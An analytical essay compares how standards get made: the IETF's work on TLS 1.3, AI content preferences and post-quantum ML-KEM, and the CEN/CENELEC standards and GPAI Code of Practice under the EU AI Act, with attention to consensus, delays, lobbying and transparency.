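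The IETF's full slogan is "rough consensus and running code". Running code is working software, which the IETF trusts over theoretical designs. If two teams write programs from the same draft and the programs can't work together, the draft is probably unclear. If someone objects that a design is too slow, engineers can measure its speed. Existing code can also make old designs harder to replace.

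### TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. The first draft of version 1.3 appeared in April 2014, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018. Its editor, Eric Rescorla, produced 29 drafts in those 52 months. At the rate Epoch AI counted for language models, the leading model would have changed about 32 times over the same period.

One of the group's first decisions, in July 2014, was to drop RSA key exchange, an old way of agreeing on a key, along with the form of Diffie–Hellman that reuses a fixed key. In RSA key exchange, the browser picks a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key, so anyone who records the traffic and later steals the server's private key can read everything. In the alternative, ephemeral Diffie–Hellman, both sides create temporary keys for each connection and then delete them, so a stolen long-term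 key can't decrypt old recordings. Cryptographers call this *forward secrecy*.

More than two years later, in September 2016, Andrew Kennedy wrote to the group's mailing list on behalf of BITS, the technology division of an American association of financial companies, asking the group to keep RSA. Banks inspected traffic inside their own data centers to find fraud and malware and to diagnose failures. To do this, they gave their monitoring equipment a copy of the server's private key, but with forward secrecy that key can't decrypt the traffic. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson opposed the request, replying that the group was trying to build a more secure Internet and that RSA had disappeared about a dozen drafts earlier. Others pointed out that banks could keep using TLS 1.2 internally or have their servers pass session keys to the monitoring tools.

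In 2017 the operators and their supporters returned with drafts for optional ways to let monitoring equipment decrypt TLS 1.3. Opponents answered that a government or an Internet provider could use the same mechanism. In March 2018 the chairs asked for a hum in London. The room was divided, and they found no consensus to take up the work. ETSI, a European standards body, published its own variant for company networks later that year.

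By Resnick's test, the group addressed the operators' objection without accommodating it. The default also helped the majority, because RSA was already gone when the banks arrived. The banks needed consensus to bring it back, whereas in 2014 they could have insisted that the group answer them before removing it. The people a decision affects may not be reading the mailing list, even when it is open to everyone.

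Researchers had found many of the flaws in older versions of TLS after millions of people were using them, but they analyzed TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft. Cas Cremers, Marko Horvat, Sam Scott and Thyla van der Merwe modeled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for possible attacks, and added a planned feature that let a client prove its identity later in the connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client in a resumed session. The working group confirmed the problem, and its later drafts have the client sign more information, which prevents the attack.

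Faulty network equipment then delayed TLS 1.3 by most of a year. Many companies and schools send their traffic through firewalls and proxies, some of which dropped connections they didn't recognize. When Google turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 in Chrome in early 2017, thousands of school laptops in Maryland lost their connections, and Google turned it off again. Browser makers could not ship a protocol that cut off their users, so engineers tried variations on real traffic and measured how often each failed. In November 2017, draft 22 made the start of a TLS 1.3 connection look like a TLS 1.2 client resuming an earlier session, and failures fell to about the level of TLS 1.2.

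In the extra years, engineers repaired the authentication design and made the protocol work on the existing Internet. Users also got faster connections and forward secrecy in every key exchange that relies on public keys. Consensus was probably not the main cause of the delay, since a single decider would also have had to wait for the security analysis and work around the broken proxies. The argument with the banks took a lot of effort, but engineers worked on the other problems during it. The delay also did fairly little harm, because a website with a well-configured TLS 1.2 server was reasonably safe.

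### The AI Preferences working group

Publishers who don't want AI companies to train models on their pages have no comparably good fallback. Most use robots.txt, a file for asking crawlers to stay away from parts of a site. Its rules apply to individual crawlers, so a publisher can't use it to let a search engine index an article while forbidding everyone to train a model on it.

In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to fix this. Under its charter, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, the group is to standardize "building blocks" for expressing preferences about how content is collected and processed for AI. One document is to define a vocabulary, and others are to specify how to attach the preferences to content, either in its metadata or through the protocol that delivers it. The preferences are requests that crawlers can still ignore.

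The group planned to send both parts to the IESG in August 2025. At a meeting that summer, it was still aiming for August, and participants wanted something good enough to ship quickly, according to the minutes in IETF's *AI Preferences*. The group's last call, the final round of comments before a draft leaves a working group, then failed to produce consensus. On 23 September 2025, the area director, Mike Bishop, moved the target to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

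Publishers, AI companies and others disagreed mostly about what the words should cover:

- **Search.** According to an IETF summary that is probably AI-generated, participants contested every proposed term, including "AI output" and "foundation model production". They did agree to stop treating search as a kind of AI output. Had search stayed inside that category, a publisher who refused AI output would also have refused search.
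- **Fine-tuning.** This means training an existing model further for a narrower use. In IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), participants argued about whether it belongs in the category for producing foundation models. If it doesn't, a company could respect a publisher's refusal when it first trains a model and then fine-tune the model on the same articles.
- **Private agreements.** Some participants wanted detailed signals and a clear account of how a private agreement overrides a general preference, according to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). A newspaper might refuse training in general but license its archive to one company.

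The chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, responded by setting less ambitious goals. According to the minutes of a March 2026 IETF meeting, Nottingham said the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, and that it made progress at its interim meetings but little between them (IETF). Removing terms makes agreement easier but lets publishers express less.

The vocabulary draft that Keller and Thomson (2026) published in April carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. On 28 July 2026, the IETF still listed it as a working group document. The companion draft on attaching preferences had expired because nobody had updated it since October 2025. The target date for both was August 2026. A finished standard by the end of the year was very unlikely because both drafts had yet to pass last calls in the group and across the IETF, receive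 IESG approval and be edited.

Running code settled the disagreement about TLS 1.3 and faulty proxies, but it could not settle these. Engineers can measure how many connections a proxy drops, but no experiment shows whether "search" should include a written answer with links. Delay also hurts publishers more than companies, because companies can keep collecting pages while publishers have no standard way to refuse, and an article's influence is hard to remove from a trained model.

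### One lock or two

In the post-quantum dispute, people disagreed about whether the group had reached consensus. A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve mathematics that TLS commonly uses to agree on keys. Nobody is known to have one, but an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it later. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published ML-KEM, a key-exchange method built on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. A *hybrid* uses ML-KEM together with an elliptic curve, so an attacker has to break both, while *standalone* ML-KEM lacks the elliptic curve's added protection.

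The hybrid version passed after limited argument about which combinations to recommend. The IESG approved it on 11 February 2026 (IETF, *Protocol Action*, 2026), and the IETF published it as RFC 10024 that August.

Deirdre Connolly, one of the TLS working group's three chairs, wrote the standalone draft and therefore stepped aside. On 1 April 2025, the other two, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether the group should adopt it. After about 40 messages, Turner announced on 15 April that it had consensus. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) argued that the chairs had followed the wrong procedure and reached the wrong conclusion. He had already replied to Turner on the list that several people had objected to basic flaws. An area director answered that preferring a hybrid does not make standalone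 ML-KEM flawed. Another participant, who signed as Rob, thought three of Bernstein's points deserved an answer even if nobody agreed with them, which Resnick's rule also requires.

In Bernstein's account, Paul Wouters, the responsible area director, refused to consider the content of the complaint. Bernstein appealed to the IESG and also alleged conflicts of interest. The IESG asked for a new evaluation of the adoption call, which reached the same conclusion as the chairs. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, lists an IESG answer in October 2025 and IAB answers in January and June 2026, none of which stopped the draft.

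The chairs ended the draft's first last call in December 2025 without finding consensus to publish. A second followed early in 2026, and a third ran from 24 June to 8 July.

The opponents argued that dropping the elliptic curve takes a risk for almost no benefit, though they did not claim that anyone had broken ML-KEM. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), the campaigner Andrew Lee estimated that keeping the curve adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. By the sizes in the draft, those 32 bytes add less than 3% to the 1,184-byte key a browser sends for the middle version of ML-KEM. Lee also pointed to SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, which researchers broke in 2022. The cryptographer Tanja Lange warned that readers would treat any RFC as an IETF endorsement. Bernstein's suspicions go further. By August 2026, he had written nine blog posts called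 *NSA and IETF* (the NSA is the American signals intelligence agency), listed on cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). In the first, he asks whether an attacker can buy the standardization of weakened cryptography.

Supporters argued that some people will use standalone ML-KEM anyway and need a stable specification for it. Dukhovni (2026), replying to Lee, stressed that the draft was informational and carried no recommendation. The method's identifying numbers were already in the official registry, and programs were using them. Standards bodies for Wi-Fi and for open mobile networks supported publication, and the mobile standards body 3GPP wanted stable references for its post-quantum work. The NSA's list of approved algorithms requires the largest version of ML-KEM, so suppliers to American national security systems have a reason to want a specification.

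Both sides cited the same research by Nadim Kobeissi, who opposed publication. Connolly (2026), in *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, uses it as evidence that TLS keeps its security properties when a secure method like ML-KEM replaces Diffie–Hellman. Lee uses it to argue that a hybrid neutralizes every weakness of the standalone version. The two uses are compatible because Connolly's assumes that ML-KEM is secure, while the opponents worry that it might not be.

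The chairs had to decide whether the missing second lock was a fault in the draft or a reason to choose the hybrid instead. Supporters answered that anyone who wants a hybrid can use one. However, software makers and server operators usually make that choice, so part of the risk falls on people who have no say in how their messages are protected. Resnick's rule still lets a group accept a real shortcoming if it has weighed it properly.

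Salowey declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026. According to Ivezic, Salowey wrote that raw counts alone don't establish rough consensus, but he put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Within hours, the European Commission's team leader for post-quantum cryptography, Fabiana Da Pieve, asked for the numbers and the weighting method. Salowey replied that the messages were public and that the chairs would not release further detailed analysis.

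Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer but faults the counting, because someone who publishes a fraction should be able to explain how they got it. The larger gap is that the record does not include the chairs' reasons for judging each main objection answered. Lange had written on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Neither the chairs' figure of seven in ten nor a count of every message would show whether she was right.

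People also disagreed about whose messages counted. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, one participant said the chairs could ignore dozens of opponents who joined in July because they had not taken part before. Another replied that an open forum can't rank its participants. Under RFC 7282, the chairs could disregard the number of newcomers but would still have to address any new argument they raised.

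The discussion changed the draft. Muhammad Usama Sardar, an earlier critic, said that a revision had resolved his technical objections, though he gave no opinion on publication. After the third last call, Connolly added a note that "N" in the registry's "recommended" column officially means the IETF has made no statement about whether the method is suitable. She also added a warning, prompted by Jacob Appelbaum, that one side in ML-KEM recovers the exact random value the other side used, which could expose a weak random number generator. Researchers have shown how an attacker could exploit one such generator in TLS, Dual EC, which is widely suspected of containing an NSA back door.

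The IETF-wide last call opened on 30 July. By October, about 18 months after the adoption call, the IESG had approved the draft and it was waiting for an editor. It will be an informational RFC marked "N", while the most common hybrid is on the standards track and marked as recommended.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM as used today, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. At real key sizes, it would need far more computing power than the best known attacks. The panel still recommended hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported.

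The older methods may be weakening too. Mozilla engineers assume in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that well-resourced governments may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers, though Mozilla has not seen the discovery behind the official warnings. Firefox will continue to prefer the hybrid. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA, whose approved list requires ML-KEM, also points organisations to the hybrid methods in RFC 10024.

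## The European standards for the AI Act

IETF standards are voluntary, and a company that ignores one risks little more than software that can't connect to anyone else's. The European Union gives some technical standards much more weight. Once the European Commission cites a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of EU law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its solution meets the law.

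The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, depends on these standards because its own requirements are short. Its heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores credit or helps the police, and AI that keeps products like lifts and medical devices safe. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, but the legislators left it to the standards to set out what level is appropriate for a tool that sorts CVs and how its maker should measure it.

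In 1985, the EU began to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. The European Commission described this arrangement in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed rock that had damaged a building in Dublin, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the Commission must closely monitor how the standards bodies write them. The standards for the AI Act come from JTC 21, a joint committee of two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart).

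### How a clause becomes part of EU law

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat. These bodies appoint experts to the working groups that draft the standards. A clause might, for example, require the maker of a CV-screening tool to compare how often the tool wrongly rejects men and women.

The experts discuss the clause over several rounds of comments until they reach consensus, which in European standardisation means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. One expert can't block the clause alone, but consumer groups or makers of recruitment software probably could if they opposed it together. As in the IETF, a lot depends on the person who judges whether opposition is sustained, and here that person must also judge which interests are important.

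The draft then goes to *public enquiry*, normally for twelve weeks. Anyone may comment, but only through a national body, which collects its country's comments and votes on the draft. A recruiter in Lyon might point out that nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well, so the maker can't calculate how often the tool is wrong about them. The committee then has to accept each comment or explain why it didn't. It might change the clause so that the maker compares the share of men the tool recommends with the share of women.

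After that, the national bodies hold a *formal vote* on the final text, in which larger countries' votes have more weight. The vote normally takes another eight weeks, during which no one can change the technical content. If it succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

The Commission still has to decide whether to cite the standard. Its officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires, among other things, that the requirements be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests be reproducible. The Commission hires outside consultants to check many standards, but it decided to use its own staff for the AI Act. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally, and the Commission can then keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

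Three decision rules therefore apply in sequence: experts reach consensus, national bodies vote, and the Commission acts as a named decider. During the earlier stages, seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems that would prevent citation, but they do not vote or write the drafts.

### Five years and one citation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
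| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned AI Act, due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds gaps |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission issues a new request, with an August 2026 deadline |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
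| End of October 2025 | The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, goes to enquiry |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, goes to enquiry |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites EN 18286 |

*Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of Council of the EU slides for national officials, gives April 2025 as the deadline for JTC 21's work. Other accounts give August 2025 as the original target. The committee missed both dates, and in September 2025 it had not yet released a draft for public consultation.

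The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, the same month as the second deadline. Even if the committee had met that deadline, the Commission would have had no time to assess the standards, and companies would have had no time to apply them.

EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to ensure it designs, tests and monitors its products properly. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and says that providers who apply it are presumed to comply with Article 17, on quality management. The presumption does not cover the Act's articles on data, human oversight or accuracy.

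The remaining standards cover risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act) and a "trustworthiness framework", along with narrower subjects such as datasets, bias and computer vision. None of them had been cited in the Official Journal when the Commission cited EN 18286 there, almost a year after that standard's enquiry began. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in about May 2027, and a draft that entered enquiry after mid-December 2026 would not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the first group of high-risk duties is now due to start.

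### The October 2025 measures

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

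Some members of the committee objected, and most of the update defends the package against the charge that it sacrifices inclusiveness and consensus. CEN and CENELEC said that the small group would only consolidate the drafts, that the working groups would still see them, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. They said they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. They called the measures temporary and promised that JTC 21 would begin preparing the next version immediately after publication.

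The case for the small drafting group is good, because twenty people are slow to write a sentence together. IETF working groups also leave the writing to one or two editors, but the editors' text still needs the group's rough consensus. Under the October measures, the working groups could comment on the small group's text, but the update doesn't say that they had to approve it or that the small group had to answer their comments. An expert who had worked on a draft for three years could see it come back with a clause the working group had rejected, and have only one last chance to comment.

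Skipping the formal vote probably does little harm in itself. The national bodies already vote during the enquiry, so a second vote on the same text would usually have the same result, and dropping it saves about eight weeks.

Putting off the comments is a much larger change. For example, the recruiter in Lyon noticed that the maker can't calculate the error rate for rejected applicants. Normally, the committee has to deal with that comment before the standard exists. Under the October procedure, if enough national bodies approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish the faulty clause and the committee considers the comment afterwards. By then the Commission may have cited the standard, and companies may have built their testing around it. At this stage the process is a weighted majority vote, and it no longer meets the test that a group seeking consensus must answer a reasoned objection before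 it acts.

The CEN and CENELEC committee can replace a bad clause in a standard's second edition, but this is slow because a new edition needs its own draft, enquiry and citation. The revised clause can't help the applicants whom companies reject in the meantime. The Commission's assessment catches some errors before citation, since it includes checking whether tests are reproducible. However, the Commission says that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law, so a lawful but badly designed clause could pass.

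The measures would have been easier to defend if the boards had sorted the comments. Before publication, the committee could have resolved any comment claiming that a clause was unsafe, unlawful or impossible to carry out, and left comments about wording or preference for the next edition. Whoever sorted the comments would have had a lot of power, but probably less than the small group had.

### Why the standards were late

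The first request gave the committee 23 months. The Commission says a European standard takes six years on average, so a committee working at that speed would have missed the deadline by about four years. The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that JTC 21 was slow, and much of the fault lies with whoever thought 23 months would be enough for the first standards of their kind.

The EU institutions were also still negotiating the AI Act when the request came in May 2023. They didn't publish the final text until July 2024, so for more than a year the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change. This explains much of the delay before mid-2024, but less of it afterwards, when the wording was settled. The revised request followed in the second quarter of 2025, at about the time the first deadline passed.

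In its slides from September 2025, the committee gives three other reasons: the standards are technically complex, consensus among many kinds of participants takes time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The committee also asks the national bodies to submit high-quality comments that reflect a national consensus, which suggests that some comments fell short. Poor comments take time because the committee has to answer them too. Inexperience should matter less each year as the experts learn the work.

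Experts from organisations in more than 20 countries take part in JTC 21, but the committee's size slows its work much less than it would if consensus in CEN and CENELEC required unanimity. JTC 21 also divides the drafting among working groups.

According to the Commission, one working group in the committee is responsible for both the quality management and risk management standards. The quality management draft went to enquiry in October 2025 and the risk management draft seven months later. The group's size, its rules and presumably most of its members were the same for both, so the gap is probably due mostly to differences between the subjects. The group may also have chosen to put quality management first.

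For quality management, the committee could borrow a lot from general standards such as ISO 9001, which companies have used since 1987. There is no similar tradition for deciding which risks to people's rights are acceptable in an AI system. The Commission decided that an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could not satisfy the Act's article on quality management, finding that the standard and the Act understand "risk" differently. In most management standards, risk concerns an organisation's own objectives. For the maker of a CV-screening tool, that could mean losing customers after a scandal. The Act is concerned with harm to other people, such as the women whom the tool rejects unfairly.

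About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. A faster vote could not have fixed these problems.

Fundamental rights are particularly hard to put into a technical standard. Suppose the CV-screening tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women. A standard could require, for example, that the lower rate be at least four-fifths of the higher one. This tool would just pass, and anyone could reproduce the test. But under EU law, whether such a difference is discrimination depends on whether the employer can justify it, and courts decide this case by case. A committee that sets a number is deciding a question of discrimination law that many people would not want it to decide. If the committee writes only that the difference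 should be "justified", the clause leaves room for the arbitrary choices that the Commission's checklist forbids.

The unrealistic schedule therefore best explains why all the standards missed their dates, while the lack of a settled state of the art and disputes over rights best explain why the others trailed the first. A quality management standard should go out of date slowly, because a company needs people responsible for testing whichever model it uses, but tests of accuracy or resistance to attack go out of date faster. The leading model changed many times while the committee worked, and a method for testing a system built on an early model may miss what can go wrong with a later one.

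### Who was in the room

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman. It said that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards, and that the Commission should apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These would include publishing minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and making consultants name their clients.

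The Commission has no official figures on who sits on JTC 21. It cites a questionnaire, started in March 2025 by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire covers only people who were asked and replied, and the "independents" could include a consultant whose main client sells AI. Corporate Europe Observatory wants to know who such consultants' clients are. A count of experts also doesn't show who writes the text or comes to every meeting.

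EU law names four kinds of interests that European standards bodies must include, and all four have an organisation following JTC 21:

- Small Business Standards, for small companies, leads the working group on quality and risk management.
- ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads the task group on inclusiveness.
- ANEC, for consumers, has experts in all the working groups.
- ECOS, for environmental groups, mostly watches.

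The EU pays these four organisations about €4.2 million a year between them for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the length of the process and the cost of taking part are still among their main difficulties. A long consensus process can therefore favour large companies even when it is open to everybody, because a company with a salaried standards team can attend meetings for five years more easily than a charity can. A faster process would help the charity, unless it was made faster by cutting the stages at which the charity can object.

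People outside the committee can see very little of this. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the participating bodies. Under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal who said what, or whom the speakers work for, without consent. Even the task group's newsletter, which is meant to make the work more inclusive, carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential and that readers who want details should contact their national body (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). In the post-quantum dispute, by contrast, anyone could read the messages on the IETF's list and challenge the chairs' estimate of the support.

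In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. It later told the European Ombudsman that five officials from its AI Office could open the committee's online folders, but that these list only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission had also said that data protection and copyright prevented it from releasing the minutes, as the Ombudsman noted in the letter opening its inquiry on 26 September 2025.

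The Commission gave further reasons in February 2026. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public's right to read EU law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It also said that the rules for its expert groups don't suit a standards committee, because members of those groups must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that make AI systems, which have much of the expertise.

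This is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but not against publishing who they work for. The IETF lets employees of Google and the NSA take part, and the other participants usually know where they work. The copyright argument is stronger for drafts than for minutes, because drafts become products that the standards bodies sell. Confidentiality may have one advantage for consensus, since an expert can more easily concede a point if the employer's competitors won't read about it.

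In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found that important questions remained open. A 2024 judgment had established a right to see finished harmonised standards, but the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in disclosing agendas, minutes and the list of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

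On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns the standards bodies' work, but she addressed it to the Commission because her office supervises EU institutions, not private associations. The Commission doesn't have to comply. When she made the request, the first standard had been part of EU law for more than five weeks.

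### What the delay cost

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package to reduce the burden of digital rules on companies. The proposal came during JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) lists for 18 to 21 November. The postponement became law in July 2026, days before the duties would have begun. The duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing moved by sixteen months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

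Missing standards were only part of the reason. Companies had also been lobbying for lighter rules, and the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was late. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, another commentary for businesses, says the lack of final guidance and harmonised standards was making the August 2026 date unrealistic for many companies.

For the people the Act is supposed to protect, this means another sixteen months in which the maker of a CV-screening tool has no duty under the Act to manage its risks, check its training data or let a person oversee it. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but rejected applicants can rarely use these laws because they don't know how the tool treated everyone else. The high-risk duties are valuable because they require the maker to look for problems before anyone complains.

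The loss is smaller than sixteen months of full protection, however. If the duties had started in August 2026 without standards, each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and regulators would have had no agreed measure to judge the guess by. Large companies could have paid lawyers to work it out, while small ones might have withdrawn a useful product or ignored the law. But a company doesn't need a European standard to keep logs or to put somebody in charge of overseeing a system. The legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on a measurement. I think that would have been better, though it would have complicated the law further.

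Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission fill the gap by writing its own *common specifications*, which give the same presumption of compliance as harmonised standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, but might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. For general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, the EU used a code of practice drafted by independent experts instead of waiting for the standards bodies.

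The postponement also changed what happens if the committee fails to agree. In its original proposal, the Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Slow work by the committee could therefore have delayed the duties for companies, some of which have employees on the committee. The final law has fixed dates instead, so if there is no standard in December 2027, the duties begin anyway and companies have to comply without the presumption. That gives the companies a reason to finish. There is no evidence that anyone slowed the work deliberately, but outsiders cannot check because the minutes are closed.

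### Six years or four

In October 2026, the Commission cited EN 18286 and proposed a reform of European standardisation that aims to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the first request to citation, which is already under four years, or five years and four months counted from the founding of JTC 21. It still came too late for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026. Had it taken four years from the first request, it would have been cited in May 2027, nine months after that date.

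The Commission can't save two years by shortening the votes, because a twelve-week enquiry and an eight-week formal vote take up only about 6% of a six-year process. Most of the rest goes into drafting, resolving comments and waiting for the next meeting. Some of that is easy to cut, and CEN and CENELEC had already shortened their administrative steps for JTC 21 by September 2025. Paying experts to draft full time would probably help more, since many of them do it alongside another job. It would also help organisations that can't afford to attend.

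For the AI Act, the order of events mattered more than the average time a standard takes. The EU first set the date when the duties would apply, requested the standards while it was still writing the law, and assumed that the committee would finish in under two years. It could instead have each duty apply a set time after the Commission cites the standard, which would give the committee control of the timetable again. Or it could set a date and have its own common specifications ready in case the committee misses it, so that a late standard would no longer be a reason to postpone the law.

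## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU chose a faster method for the models behind chatbots than the one that produced EN 18286. The AI Act calls these *general-purpose AI models* because they can do a wide range of tasks and other companies build products on them. Their makers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, too early for a committee to finish a standard. The Act therefore provides for a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote for the Commission while about a thousand participants commented. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while those that don't sign have to show this in some other way.

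The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern every maker of general-purpose AI models. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

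### Who wrote, who commented and who approved

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, invited people to take part in drafting the code. Model makers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, campaign groups and academics joined, and member states and foreign public bodies sent representatives or observers. The office set up four working groups and appointed their chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied, looking for expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against systemic risk.

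According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. The chairs published a draft, discussed it online with the working groups, met the model makers in separate workshops, and reported to the plenary, the assembly of all participants, before writing the next draft. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess the final text, and the Commission could approve it.

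No participant had a vote or a veto. The chairs took polls during meetings, but only to inform their own drafting. They decided the wording, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether providers could use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act.

### Three drafts in four months

A consultation that closed in September 2024 brought in 427 submissions. The opening plenary followed on 30 September and the first workshop for model makers on 23 October. The drafts then came quickly:

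| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment | Wait for the next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days | 21 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days | 55 days |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days | 102 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | none | |

The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They had three weeks to read them and write a new draft, which meant reading about 17 a day, including weekends. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they admitted that they had mostly clarified the text and added detail. If a passage had not changed, they wrote, "we simply may not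 have addressed these aspects yet".

The second round was nominally longer, but it ran over Christmas. Three of its five working group meetings fell on or after the day written comments closed, leaving participants little or no time to comment in writing on what they had learned there. The third draft was due in mid-February and came more than three weeks late.

The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the finished Code. The chairs missed it by ten weeks, which left companies 23 days between publication and the start of their duties. The whole process still took only 283 days from the opening plenary. At the pace Epoch AI counted, the leading model would have changed about six times in that time, compared with about 25 times between the Commission's first request for standards and its citation of EN 18286.

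### Which risks a company has to assess

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every company with a model in the top class would have to treat as systemic: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The chairs who wrote the draft also asked which risks they should add, but the final list was shorter.

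In the second draft, the chairs introduced a weaker category of additional risks that companies only had to consider, and put many threats to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment there. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical words in confidential papers to member states, that discrimination belonged there too. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes these papers. In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the weaker category. A company would have to look into it only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

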